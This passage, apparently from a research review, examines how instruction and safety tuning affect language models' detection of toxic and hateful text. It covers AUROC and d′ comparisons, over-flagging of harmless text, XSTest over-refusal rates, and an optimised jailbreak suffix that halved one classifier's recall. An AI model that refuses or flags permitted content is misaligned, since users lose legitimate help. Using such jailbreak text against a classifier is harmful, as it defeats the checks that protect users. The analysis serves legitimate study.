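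Tuning appears to improve models' ability to distinguish toxic from non-toxic content, although the improvement would not have been visible from recall alone in two of the three families. There are several reasons to be cautious about this result.

The base and tuned models got different prompts. The base models got a one-line instruction followed by the conversation and "Answer (Yes or No)". The tuned models got a longer prompt that cast them as a safety agent, marked the start and end of the conversation, and required a one-word reply. It also included a "definition" of the risk, but this only stated that the message counted as universally harmful. Azmat and colleagues had adjusted the wording to get the best performance from each type of model. This is a reasonable way to find out which model is more useful, but some of the difference may come from the prompts. Giving both versions the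 same plain prompt, as Laubrock did, would have ruled that out.

The prompt with four examples may have suited base models poorly. It labelled the responses "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No", and a base model could easily treat "Positive" as approval of the response. This might explain why the examples lowered AUROC in five of the nine comparisons, and why Mistral's fell below chance in two of them.

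Some of the base models' answers may also be missing. For most models, the published figures on the XSTest responses imply that about 17% or 18% of the items were harmful. For Llama's base model, tested zero-shot, they imply about 12%, although the test set was the same. The researchers most likely dropped answers they could not use, but an error in the table could also explain the difference.

On one further test set, whose labels record whether a response was a refusal, Llama's AUROC instead fell from 0.759 before tuning to 0.354 afterwards. The published prompts are about harm, not refusal, so a model that correctly gave refusals a low harm score could do badly. The result is probably weak evidence about how well the model recognises toxic text.

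### Does the gap survive other methods?

Examples in the prompt teach a model the answer format and show it where a particular dataset draws the line between hateful and harmless. Chat-tuned models benefit from the second effect too. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of GPT-3.5 on hate speech in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in the Latin alphabet. A few labelled examples raised its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.91, and both precision and recall increased. GPT-3.5 was already tuned to answer questions, so the examples must have taught it something besides the format.

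*AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, shows a similar pattern. Five examples added about 20 points of F1 for Google's Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 70B, and increasing the number to 10 or 20 added only about 3 more. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 61.9 with no examples to 70.8 with 20. But in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), every prompt with examples that was tried on a four-billion-parameter model did worse than the zero-shot prompt. So a base model's improvement with examples does not measure how much of its earlier failure came from format.

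Answer probabilities are a cleaner fix. Azmat and colleagues already used them to calculate their AUROC figures, and the gap was still there. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) used them to recover answers when a model refused to deal with hateful text or gave a relevant explanation without a clear yes or no. They took whatever the model had written, added the tag that was supposed to come just before the answer, and checked whether "Yes" or "No" was the more probable next word. They note that discarding these cases would have biased the results against smaller models in particular. However, the method produces an answer even when the model may not clearly favour either one.

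A classifier trained on a model's activations does not need the model to write an answer. Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *LLMs and Finetuning* with the base model LLaMA-7B and with Vicuna-7B, a chat model made by training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. They first searched the models' written answers for keywords, with little success, because the answers contained too many extra words. They then fed texts into each model, took the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden layer, and trained a small classifier on them, using 2,000 labelled examples from each of nine hate speech datasets.

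The gap almost vanished, with the best versions of LLaMA and Vicuna scoring within 0.007 F1 of each other on every dataset. Both scored 0.994 on posts from the social network Gab, and they scored 0.959 and 0.960 on Reddit comments. Taken at face value, this means that chat tuning added almost no information about hate speech to the model.

The scores are suspiciously high. Nasir and colleagues tested each classifier on the whole dataset, including the 2,000 examples it was trained on, which made up two thirds of one dataset. They also suspect that LLaMA had seen some of the datasets in pretraining. Even this would not easily explain why a classifier trained on Reddit comments scored 0.992 on Gab posts, when the best earlier model trained on Gab itself scored 0.896. The correct labels may have leaked into the classifiers' inputs. The researchers formatted every text with an instruction, an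 input and an output, and in their fine-tuning data the output was the correct label. If they left the label in when they extracted the activations, the classifiers could have relied on it instead of the text. Even without a leak, a real difference between the two models would not show up when both score close to 1.

Better evidence that base models can do the task comes from Girón and colleagues. They started from base checkpoints, added a small classification layer, and trained each model on one of three hate speech datasets. Then they tested it on HateCheck, which was not part of the training. For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of each model for a zero-shot verdict. These are the AUROC values on HateCheck:

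| Model | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Base, trained on HateXplain | Base, trained on Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.958 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.835 | 0.951 | 0.915 | 0.893 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.843 | 0.964 | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.877 | 0.965 | 0.524 | 0.954 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.868 | 0.906 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

After this training, every base model except Mistral 24B comfortably beat its chat-tuned version. Mistral 24B dropped almost to chance on HateCheck after training on HateXplain, so the method can go badly wrong. But most of the base models separated HateCheck's hateful sentences from its harmless ones very well, without any instruction tuning or RLHF.

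The comparison between base and chat-tuned models is unfair because Girón and colleagues trained only the base models on labelled hate speech. Testing whether chat tuning adds anything would require giving both versions the same extra training. Their results do show that a model doesn't need RLHF to become good at classifying hate speech. Studies of internal states would be needed to determine whether the base model already represented the distinction or learned it from the labels.

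### Do further rounds help?

Kumarage and colleagues credited GPT-3.5's many rounds of RLHF, so one check is whether GPT-3.5 improved as OpenAI kept updating it. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) compared two versions on Reddit moderation. For each of 95 subreddits, which are communities with their own rules, the researchers took 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. They gave GPT-3.5 a description of the subreddit and its rules, then asked whether it would remove each comment.

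These are the medians across the 95 subreddits for the version that OpenAI released on 1 March 2023 and the one it released on 13 June:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| June 2023 | 63% | 83% | 40% | 53% |

The prompts and comments were the same, so the change came from the model. On recall, F1 and accuracy the newer version looks worse. But the sample contained equal numbers of removed and untouched comments, which makes it possible to estimate the false-alarm rate from precision and recall:

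false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives 21% for March and 8% for June. Discrimination and threshold are then

March: d′ = z(0.63) − z(0.21) ≈ 1.14, c ≈ 0.24

June: d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.08) ≈ 1.14, c ≈ 0.82

By this estimate, the two versions were equally good at identifying comments that moderators had removed, but the June version had a higher threshold for removing a comment. The estimate is rough because the median precision and median recall may come from different subreddits. Using accuracy instead of precision gives a d′ of about 0.95 for March and 0.83 for June, a small decline.

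Kumarage and colleagues tested the same June version on HateCheck, where its threshold was low, with a c of about −0.7, and it flagged 27% of harmless sentences. On Reddit it did not flag most of the removed comments. A model's readiness to call text unacceptable can vary from task to task.

The comparison shows that an update can cut recall by 23 points with little or no change in discrimination. OpenAI did not disclose what it changed between March and June, so the comparison cannot show whether extra RLHF made GPT-3.5 more lenient or whether it affected discrimination. The update may have included more preference training, different data, or something unrelated to either, and Kumar and colleagues say the reason for the shift is unclear.

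Moderators' decisions are also an imperfect guide to toxicity. The June version got 82% accuracy on r/movies but only 38% on r/askscience, where experts answer questions and a polite comment can still break the rules. When two people reviewed its mistakes on r/worldnews, they sided with the model on 48% of the comments that it had flagged but the moderators had not, including a plain insult that the moderators had missed. Missing context also caused some errors. In a later test on live comments, the researchers retested mistakes on replies by showing the model the parent comment, which corrected 35% of them.

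The same researchers ran a second experiment that tested toxicity more directly. They drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments from a collection of Reddit, Twitter and 4chan comments, each rated by five people. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". They gave the models Perspective's definition of toxicity (a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion) and asked for a score from 1 to 10. The last three columns here are calculated from the published precision and recall.

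| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.66 | 0.64 | 61% | 29% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 73% | 30% | 1.14 | −0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 81% | 35% | 1.27 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 78% | 32% | 1.24 | −0.15 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.70 | 0.74 | 86% | 48% | 1.12 | −0.52 |

All four language models beat Perspective, but they performed similarly to one another. Gemini Pro had the highest recall because it flagged the most text, and its discrimination (d′) was no better than GPT-3's. Kumar and colleagues interpret the small differences as a sign that larger models bring little extra benefit. The same argument applies to tuning, because OpenAI changed both size and training between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and all of those changes together raised d′ by about 0.1.

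The "GPT-3" in this comparison was probably one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned versions rather than a base model. The prompt required a score and an explanation in a strict data format and gave no examples, which a base model would have struggled with. If so, the table suggests that early tuning brings most of the benefit and later changes add little.

The human ratings may also hide some improvement. People disagree about what is toxic, so even a model that applied a consistent standard perfectly would disagree with the median rating fairly often. When reviewers looked at 100 comments that were rated harmless but that GPT-4 had flagged, they thought GPT-4 was right about 28 of them. A better model could lose as many points on such comments as it gained elsewhere.

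Small changes to the test affected the results much more than changing the model did. Removing the definition of toxicity from GPT-3.5's prompt cut its recall from 84% to 13% on a sample of 1,000 comments, while precision rose from 69% to 85%. This mostly reflects a higher threshold for labelling a comment toxic, although GPT-3.5 also seems to have become worse at distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones. The choice of cut-off on the 10-point scale mattered almost as much. Raising it from 2 to 10 cut GPT-3.5's recall from 98% to 34% and increased its precision from 53% to 88%.

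None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. Azmat and colleagues tested models only at the start and end of tuning, and the vendors' version numbers don't show which stage changed. Li and colleagues tested models after each stage, but their test had no harmless examples. A proper test could run HateCheck with the same prompt on the copies of Olmo 3 from after each stage of tuning and compare AUROC. If AUROC rose only after preference training, that would be the first good reason to credit preference training with the improvement.

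### How well current models do

Scores still depend heavily on the test. For eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, Girón and colleagues found these ranges of zero-shot AUROC:

| Test set | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.718 | 0.877 |
| ETHOS | 0.713 | 0.853 |
| Stormfront | 0.726 | 0.815 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.599 | 0.696 |
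| HateXplain | 0.534 | 0.662 |

On HateXplain, a set of social media posts that separates hate speech from merely offensive language, even the best of these models scored not far above chance. The HateCheck scores are also well below the roughly 0.97 that the bell-curve model estimated for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Different models and prompts may explain some of the gap, but the bell-curve estimates were probably too high. The newer scores may be a little low. Girón and colleagues describe taking the yes and no probabilities after the model has written a justification, which has often settled the answer by then and leaves little gradation in the scores.

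Mistral 24B classified text much better when the researchers asked it ten narrower questions instead of asking for a verdict. The questions included whether the text targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it. A simple decision tree, trained on other datasets, combined the answers. Mistral's score rose from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck and from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the zero-shot scores had understated what it could recognise.

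Larger open models do reasonably well when asked directly. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports accuracies of about 0.78 to 0.81 on text for models including Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched on, to relabel the machine-written statements that Shen and colleagues had labelled by hand. It agreed with the human labels on hate and non-hate 86.6% of the time. Its recall was 92% and its precision 82%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 18% and a d′ of 2.3. Agreement varied by group, from an F1 of 0.75 for statements about Asian people to 0.96 for statements about Christians.

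GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, and a larger one might do better. But Becker and colleagues note that TweetHate, a dedicated hate speech classifier from the original HateBench tests, had already matched GPT-5-mini's accuracy of 0.866 on those statements. Its precision was higher, at 0.89.

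## What happens when safety tuning is weak or removed?

A chat model learns both to answer questions and to avoid harmful responses, so a comparison with its base model can't show which kind of training helped it recognise toxic text. A better test compares models that all follow instructions but have had different amounts of safety tuning. In two recent studies that did this, the models with more safety tuning classified toxic text more accurately, but the models also differed in other ways, so neither study isolates the effect of safety tuning. A third experiment suggests that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them internally from harmless ones.

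### Censored and uncensored models

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared "uncensored" chat models, altered to refuse less, with more heavily safety-tuned ("censored") ones on explicit and implicit hate speech. The censored models did better, scoring 69.0% on a measure called strict accuracy, against 64.1% for the uncensored ones.

The size of the gap is uncertain. In an August 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7% for the censored models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The published version lowered the censored score and kept the uncensored one, which reduced the gap from 14.6 points to 4.9. That reduction is about twice the size of the remaining gap.

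A difference in threshold alone could also produce a five-point gap. On a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, a model with a d′ of about 1 would be 69% accurate if it flagged 31% of the harmless texts, but only 64% accurate if it flagged 62% of them.

Refusals also cause a problem, because the two groups of models refuse at different rates. If researchers count a refusal as an error, a censored model loses points on texts it may have recognised. If they count it as "hateful", as Kumarage and colleagues did with warnings, the model's recall and false alarms may both increase.

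Selvaganapathy and Nasim also gave the models political personas by instructing them to answer as someone with particular political views. Personas influenced the uncensored models more than the censored ones. In the preprint, they describe safety alignment as a "strong ideological anchor", but in the published version they say only that models that performed better were also more resistant to personas. A model that is easier to influence is not necessarily worse at the task. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, personas left overall accuracy almost unchanged but shifted the balance between precision and recall, as changing the classification threshold would.

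All the models in both groups had serious trouble with irony and other nuanced language, and their performance varied a lot depending on who the hate speech targeted. They were also overconfident, and their stated certainty was unreliable. A moderator therefore couldn't safely accept a model's high-confidence verdicts and review only the rest.

In the published version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim attribute the differences to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety alignment in isolation. The change is sensible because deployed chat models can differ in base model, size and instruction data as well as in safety tuning, and altering a model to refuse less might damage other abilities. Moderators can use a test of finished models to choose one, but not to determine which of these differences made it better.

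*Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) claims the opposite, that alignment has reduced language models' ability to detect obvious racial slurs. Its conclusion that this is widespread among open models is a deduction. Refusals could reconcile the two positions, because a safety-tuned model that avoids dealing with a slur gives no usable classification of it, even if it recognises the slur.

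### Using a model's caution as a toxicity detector

*Optimus*, published in 2026, turns Llama-2-Chat's caution into a classifier. Cheruvu and colleagues designed it for developers who train chatbots on conversations from untrusted sources, which may contain abuse that the chatbot would learn to imitate. They show Llama-2-Chat a conversation and ask whether it is safe to generate the next turn, yes or no. They then compare the probabilities of the two answers,

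P(no) = p("no") / [p("no") + p("yes")]

and label the conversation toxic if P(no) is at least 0.5. To reduce the effect of wording, they had ChatGPT write ten versions of the prompt and averaged the results.

The researchers tested the classifier on two collections of short exchanges. The first had 12,000 exchanges from Reddit and chatbot conversations with offensive responses, including insults, threats and hate speech. The second had 2,200 exchanges in which the response agreed with something toxic, expressed a biased opinion, or overlooked signs that the other person was in distress. Each collection also had an equal number of harmless exchanges.

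Taking the best Llama-2-Chat model for each of the two collections gives an average F1 of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. The 13-billion-parameter version did best on the first collection and the seven-billion-parameter version on the second. Either one alone would have averaged 89% or 90%. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, averaged only 78%.

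The researchers also tried the method on Vicuna, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML, which had instruction tuning but no comparable safety tuning. These are the results on the offensive exchanges, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 81.9% | 2.5% | 88.8% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 85.8% | 2.1% | 91.2% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
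| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 72.9% | 7.2% | 79.6% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 68.0% | 13.4% | 73.7% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Vicuna 33B | 39.3% | 5.7% | 49.7% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 37.8% | 20.5% | 47.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 72.2% | 63.0% | 61.4% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 55.3% | 0.5% | 71.0% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Perspective | 52.1% | 0.4% | 68.4% | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The results on the second collection were similar. Vicuna 13B had an F1 of 68.5% there, OPT-IML 62.9%, FLAN-T5 43.1% and Vicuna 33B 40.5%.

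Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that the method works best with safety-aligned models. That is a fair reading of the table, and the models differ in more than threshold, since Llama-2-Chat 13B had about twice the d′ of Vicuna 13B, a model of the same size. But the comparison doesn't show that safety tuning improved recognition, for several reasons.

None of the three comparison families is Llama 2 without its safety tuning. Vicuna 1.3, the version tested, is based on the original LLaMA, which was pretrained differently from Llama 2. It was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. FLAN-T5 is a Google model with a different architecture. OPT-IML is based on Meta's OPT, whose largest base model barely beat guessing on HELM's toxicity test, so OPT-IML's poor result may have more to do with OPT than with the lack of safety tuning.

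The question also favours safety-tuned models, because whether a conversation is safe to continue is different from whether it is toxic. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat to back away from certain conversations, while a model without that training has little reason to connect "safe to continue" with the absence of insults. Vicuna might do much better if asked directly whether the text was abusive.

A model that recognises abuse could still reasonably answer that it is safe to continue, since it can reply politely to an insult. This might help explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat did worse than the smaller versions, although Cheruvu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Safety tuning alone can't explain the difference, because Meta safety-tuned all three models. The largest model was also much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Its recall on the offensive exchanges had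 a standard deviation of 19 points across the ten prompts, compared with 5 points for the smallest model.

Vicuna was even more sensitive to the choice of prompt, and averaging over prompts probably makes it look worse at the task than it was. Vicuna 33B flagged 5.7% of the harmless exchanges on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. With ten prompts, this is possible only if the rate was around 50% for one prompt and small for the others. Without that one prompt, Vicuna 33B's d′ would be roughly 2, about the same as that of Llama-2-Chat 70B. Its recall would still be low, but mostly because of a high threshold for answering "no".

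### The lead over commercial tools

Most of Llama-2-Chat's lead over the commercial services on offensive exchanges also comes from the threshold. OpenAI's service and Perspective both had a d′ of 2.7, only slightly below Llama-2-Chat 7B's 2.9. The two services rarely flagged anything, so they missed nearly half of the offensive exchanges but had hardly any false alarms.

If OpenAI's service had kept its d′ but used Llama-2-Chat 13B's threshold, it would have caught about 81% of the offensive exchanges and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. Its F1 would have been about 88% instead of 71%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that scores for offensive and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, and it is based on fewer than 60 false alarms. But it suggests that a developer could close most of the gap by adjusting the threshold, if the service provided scores. The service did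 not provide probabilities at the time, so the researchers used its yes-or-no flag.

The second collection partly tested the services on a task they weren't designed for. OpenAI's service caught 83.7% of the biased opinions but only 36.5% of the responses that overlooked someone's distress. Perspective caught 19.7% of those responses. Perspective looks for rude or disrespectful comments, and a reply can ignore a person's talk of self-harm while being polite. Missing such a reply is a failure to protect the user, but it is weak evidence of how well a classifier recognises toxic content.

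### Small talk as the harmless half

All the harmless exchanges came from PersonaChat, a dataset of friendly conversations between paid participants who had each received a short character description, while the toxic exchanges came from other sources. A classifier could therefore do well by flagging anything that doesn't resemble small talk, such as an argument on Reddit, whether or not it is abusive. Low false-alarm rates on PersonaChat don't show how a model would classify a heated but harmless discussion.

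The seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat flagged 2.5% of the PersonaChat exchanges, but it flagged 54% of HateCheck's harmless sentences in a test by Kumarage and colleagues. The two rates are not directly comparable because the questions and texts were different, but *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) also found that this model often labels non-hateful text as hateful. If it had flagged 54% of the harmless exchanges in *Optimus*, with the same recall, its F1 on offensive exchanges would have been about 69%, compared with 67% for a program that flagged everything.

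Cheruvu and colleagues had harder test material available in the 12,000 harmless exchanges they used to train a separate classifier to measure their chatbots' toxicity. These exchanges came from the same sources as the offensive ones, so testing Llama-2-Chat on them as well would have removed the difference in source and made the false-alarm rate much more informative.

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, tested a similar idea on more realistic material. They wanted to detect prompts that might lead a chat model to produce something harmful, a category that overlaps with abusive text but is not the same. They first had Llama 2 respond 100 times to each of 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts, and counted the refusals. With the best cut-off, this count alone sorted 80.5% of the prompts correctly. The model did not always refuse toxic prompts, but it was more likely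 to refuse them than harmless ones. A graded measure of its tendency to refuse can therefore contain information that a single response does not.

Generating 100 responses is too slow for everyday use, so Hu and colleagues looked at the scores Llama 2 gives to possible first words of its response. A high score for "Cannot", for example, suggests a refusal is likely. They tested this on 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 toxic ones from the ToxicChat collection.

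| Method | Recall at 10% false alarms | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "Cannot" | 70.7% | 34.0% | 8.3% |
| Detector trained on all first-token scores | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% |

The score for "Cannot" has a d′ of 1.8 or 1.9 at the first two false-alarm rates, well below the 2.9 of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on offensive exchanges and small talk. The method may explain some of the difference, since one refusal word is a cruder signal than a direct question about safety. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that PersonaChat made the task easier.

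Low false-alarm rates matter because toxic prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is toxic, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten harmless prompts for every toxic prompt it could catch. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the score for "Cannot" catches only one toxic prompt in twelve.

The trained detector did much better with the same model. It was a simple weighted sum of the scores for all possible first tokens, and Hu and colleagues fitted the weights on about 5,000 labelled prompts without changing the model. Llama 2's output therefore contained far more information about toxicity than how likely it was to say "Cannot" revealed. The comparison in *Optimus* calls for caution for this reason, since a poor score there could mean either that a model lacks the information or that the yes-or-no question doesn't bring it out.

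Cheruvu and colleagues showed the same problem when they attacked their own classifier. Its recall on the second collection fell by 52% when they added text they had optimised to make Llama-2-Chat answer "yes", although the attack, like any jailbreak prompt, did not change the model's weights.

### Weakening refusals in the same model

The cleanest way to study the loss of safety tuning is to test a model before and after weakening its refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this with eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained 138 new versions on ordinary data with no harmful content, which can still weaken refusals. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. In the most extreme version, it rose from 24% to 92%.

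The researchers had fitted probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the models before this extra training. They then applied the probes to the new versions without refitting them. The probes' AUROC at the last token of the request never fell below 0.9987, even in the version that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

The activations had changed more at the last token before the response, where the model computes how to begin its answer. In the versions with weakened refusals, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and the probe's original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. But the two kinds of request had started so far apart that AUROC just before the response was still at least 0.981, so a new cut-off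 would have separated them again.

The near-perfect scores are partly an artefact because, as in *Optimus*, the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. When Cao and colleagues used requests from other collections, AUROC at the end of the request was only 0.83 to 0.96 for the original models, even with ordinary harmless requests. In the versions with weakened refusals, the distance between harmful and harmless requests at that point was a median of 84% of its original value. These versions may therefore have lost some of the distinction, though far less than the change in their behaviour would suggest.

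Cao and colleagues also tested harmful requests, not hateful posts that a user asks the model to judge, and they did not ask the models for verdicts. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it answers. If weakening safety tuning changed verdicts on hate speech in the same way as refusals, the model would call fewer texts hateful, even though its internal activations still separated most hateful texts from harmless ones. Its recall, and possibly its accuracy, would fall mainly because it had a higher threshold for calling a text hateful. This could partly explain the gap that Selvaganapathy and Nasim found, but accuracy figures alone can't show whether it does.

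## Does safety tuning cause false alarms and refusals?

Safety tuning can make a chat model refuse harmless requests. Researchers have produced this effect deliberately by training models on refusals and then checking what else they refuse. It is much less clear that safety tuning makes models worse at telling toxic text from harmless text. Some tuned models label a lot of harmless text toxic (over-flagging), but others rarely do, and sometimes a small change to the prompt removes most of the false alarms.

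Safety tuning could plausibly cause false alarms, because a model trained to avoid anything dangerous may treat every swear word or mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. A moderation system built on that model would then block posts from some of the people it was meant to protect.

### The case from 2024

In *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), Zhang, He and colleagues tested three tuned models (Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B) on implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred indirectly. They removed texts with swear words from three datasets and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. Each prompt included six labelled examples. They tried five prompt formats, such as a yes-or-no question, a choice between A and B, and a gap to fill with "hateful" or "neutral".

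The table gives the lowest and highest false-alarm rates across the five formats, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20–32% | 7–13% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 33–63% | 18–41% | 5–18% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51–99% | 21–100% | 0–22% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to sensitive groups and topics. The harmless texts in Latent Hatred and SBIC include, for example, a news headline about vandals who targeted a home belonging to Black women. ToxiGen's harmless texts were milder, and the models made far fewer mistakes on them. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets may also differ in difficulty, and the ToxiGen test had only 260 texts.

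Mixtral was erratic as well as oversensitive. With the A-or-B format, it flagged every text in SBIC, hateful or not, but on ToxiGen it flagged no harmless texts and missed 84% of the hateful ones.

Llama 2 did poorly on Latent Hatred partly because it had a low threshold for flagging text as toxic and partly because it was worse than GPT-3.5 at telling toxic text from harmless text. GPT-3.5's d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.2 with every format, while Llama 2's ranged from 0.7 to 1.1. Llama 2 had its highest d′ with the gap-filling format, which also gave it the most false alarms, at 63%. It looked most balanced when it had to explain its answer step by step, which cut its false-alarm rate to 33%, but its d′ was then only 0.7.

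Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show that safety tuning caused the over-flagging. The results also don't match what is known about how cautious these developers' models were. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked models 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of them, while Mistral's seven-billion-parameter chat model, which Mistral described as intentionally unmoderated, refused 0.8%. Mixtral may have been tuned differently, but it would be odd for safety tuning to explain why a model from the less cautious developer over-flagged the most.

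The before-and-after comparison by Azmat and colleagues points the other way, since tuning cut false alarms in all three of their model families.

### Do newer models still over-flag?

Llama 2 flagged 54% of the harmless sentences in HateCheck, but the best newer models flag few of them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 95.3%, so none can have flagged more than 9.4% of the harmless sentences. These models, too, may have been trained on HateCheck.

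Group names explain few of the remaining false alarms. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But when Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical apart from the group, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests only for some groups. MiniMax had a different weakness, and flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it.

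Some of the false alarms depend on how toxic content is defined. All four models gave the wrong answer on the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but by a broader definition the models were right.

Swear words still cause false alarms in smaller open models. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two Qwen 3 models on HateCheck sentences, masking swear words or adding new ones to separate the effect of profanity from that of hatefulness. Masking the swear word in harmless sentences raised accuracy sharply, often to nearly 100%. Adding one to the end of a clean, harmless sentence lowered accuracy sharply, but adding one to a hateful sentence made little difference.

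The second result may overstate the problem, because a bare swear word after a neutral remark about immigrants could sound hostile to a person too. Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy on harmless sentences with swearing, possibly because the prompt told them to check for profanity first.

Systems other than safety-tuned chat models also rely on surface cues. Masking swear words changed Perspective's accuracy more than any language model's, although adding them affected it less. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was generally more robust than the chat models. Becker and colleagues found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful statements about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

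Models also flag text with no offensive words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged in three datasets contained no offensive terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." But comments without offensive terms outnumbered the others by at least three to one in each dataset, so offensive terms still made a false alarm much more likely. Adding a prefix that suggested a topic also changed the false-alarm rate, so the models seem to react to what a comment might be about as well as to its words.

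In the same study, commercial models had lower false-alarm rates than open ones. Commercial models probably have at least as much safety tuning, so this is further evidence against a simple link between safety tuning and over-flagging.

Overall scores can hide false alarms that cluster around one topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on language models' labels over-flagged TikTok comments about border control. These comments made up about 1% of the test set but four to five times that share of the false alarms, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Removing the topic changed the overall F1 by at most 0.004.

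Other tuned models err in opposite directions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested them on about 1,400 items from seven datasets, half harmful and half harmless. The items included hate speech, dangerous requests and descriptions of immoral actions. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from the average error rates.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed | d′ | c |
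|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% | 2.3 | 0.5 |

On ToxiGen, Llama flagged 94% of the harmless statements as toxic, while OLMo flagged 1% of them and missed 72% of the toxic ones. Both are instruction-tuned chat models, so tuning doesn't always lower the threshold for calling a statement toxic.

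### Refusing to classify or rewrite

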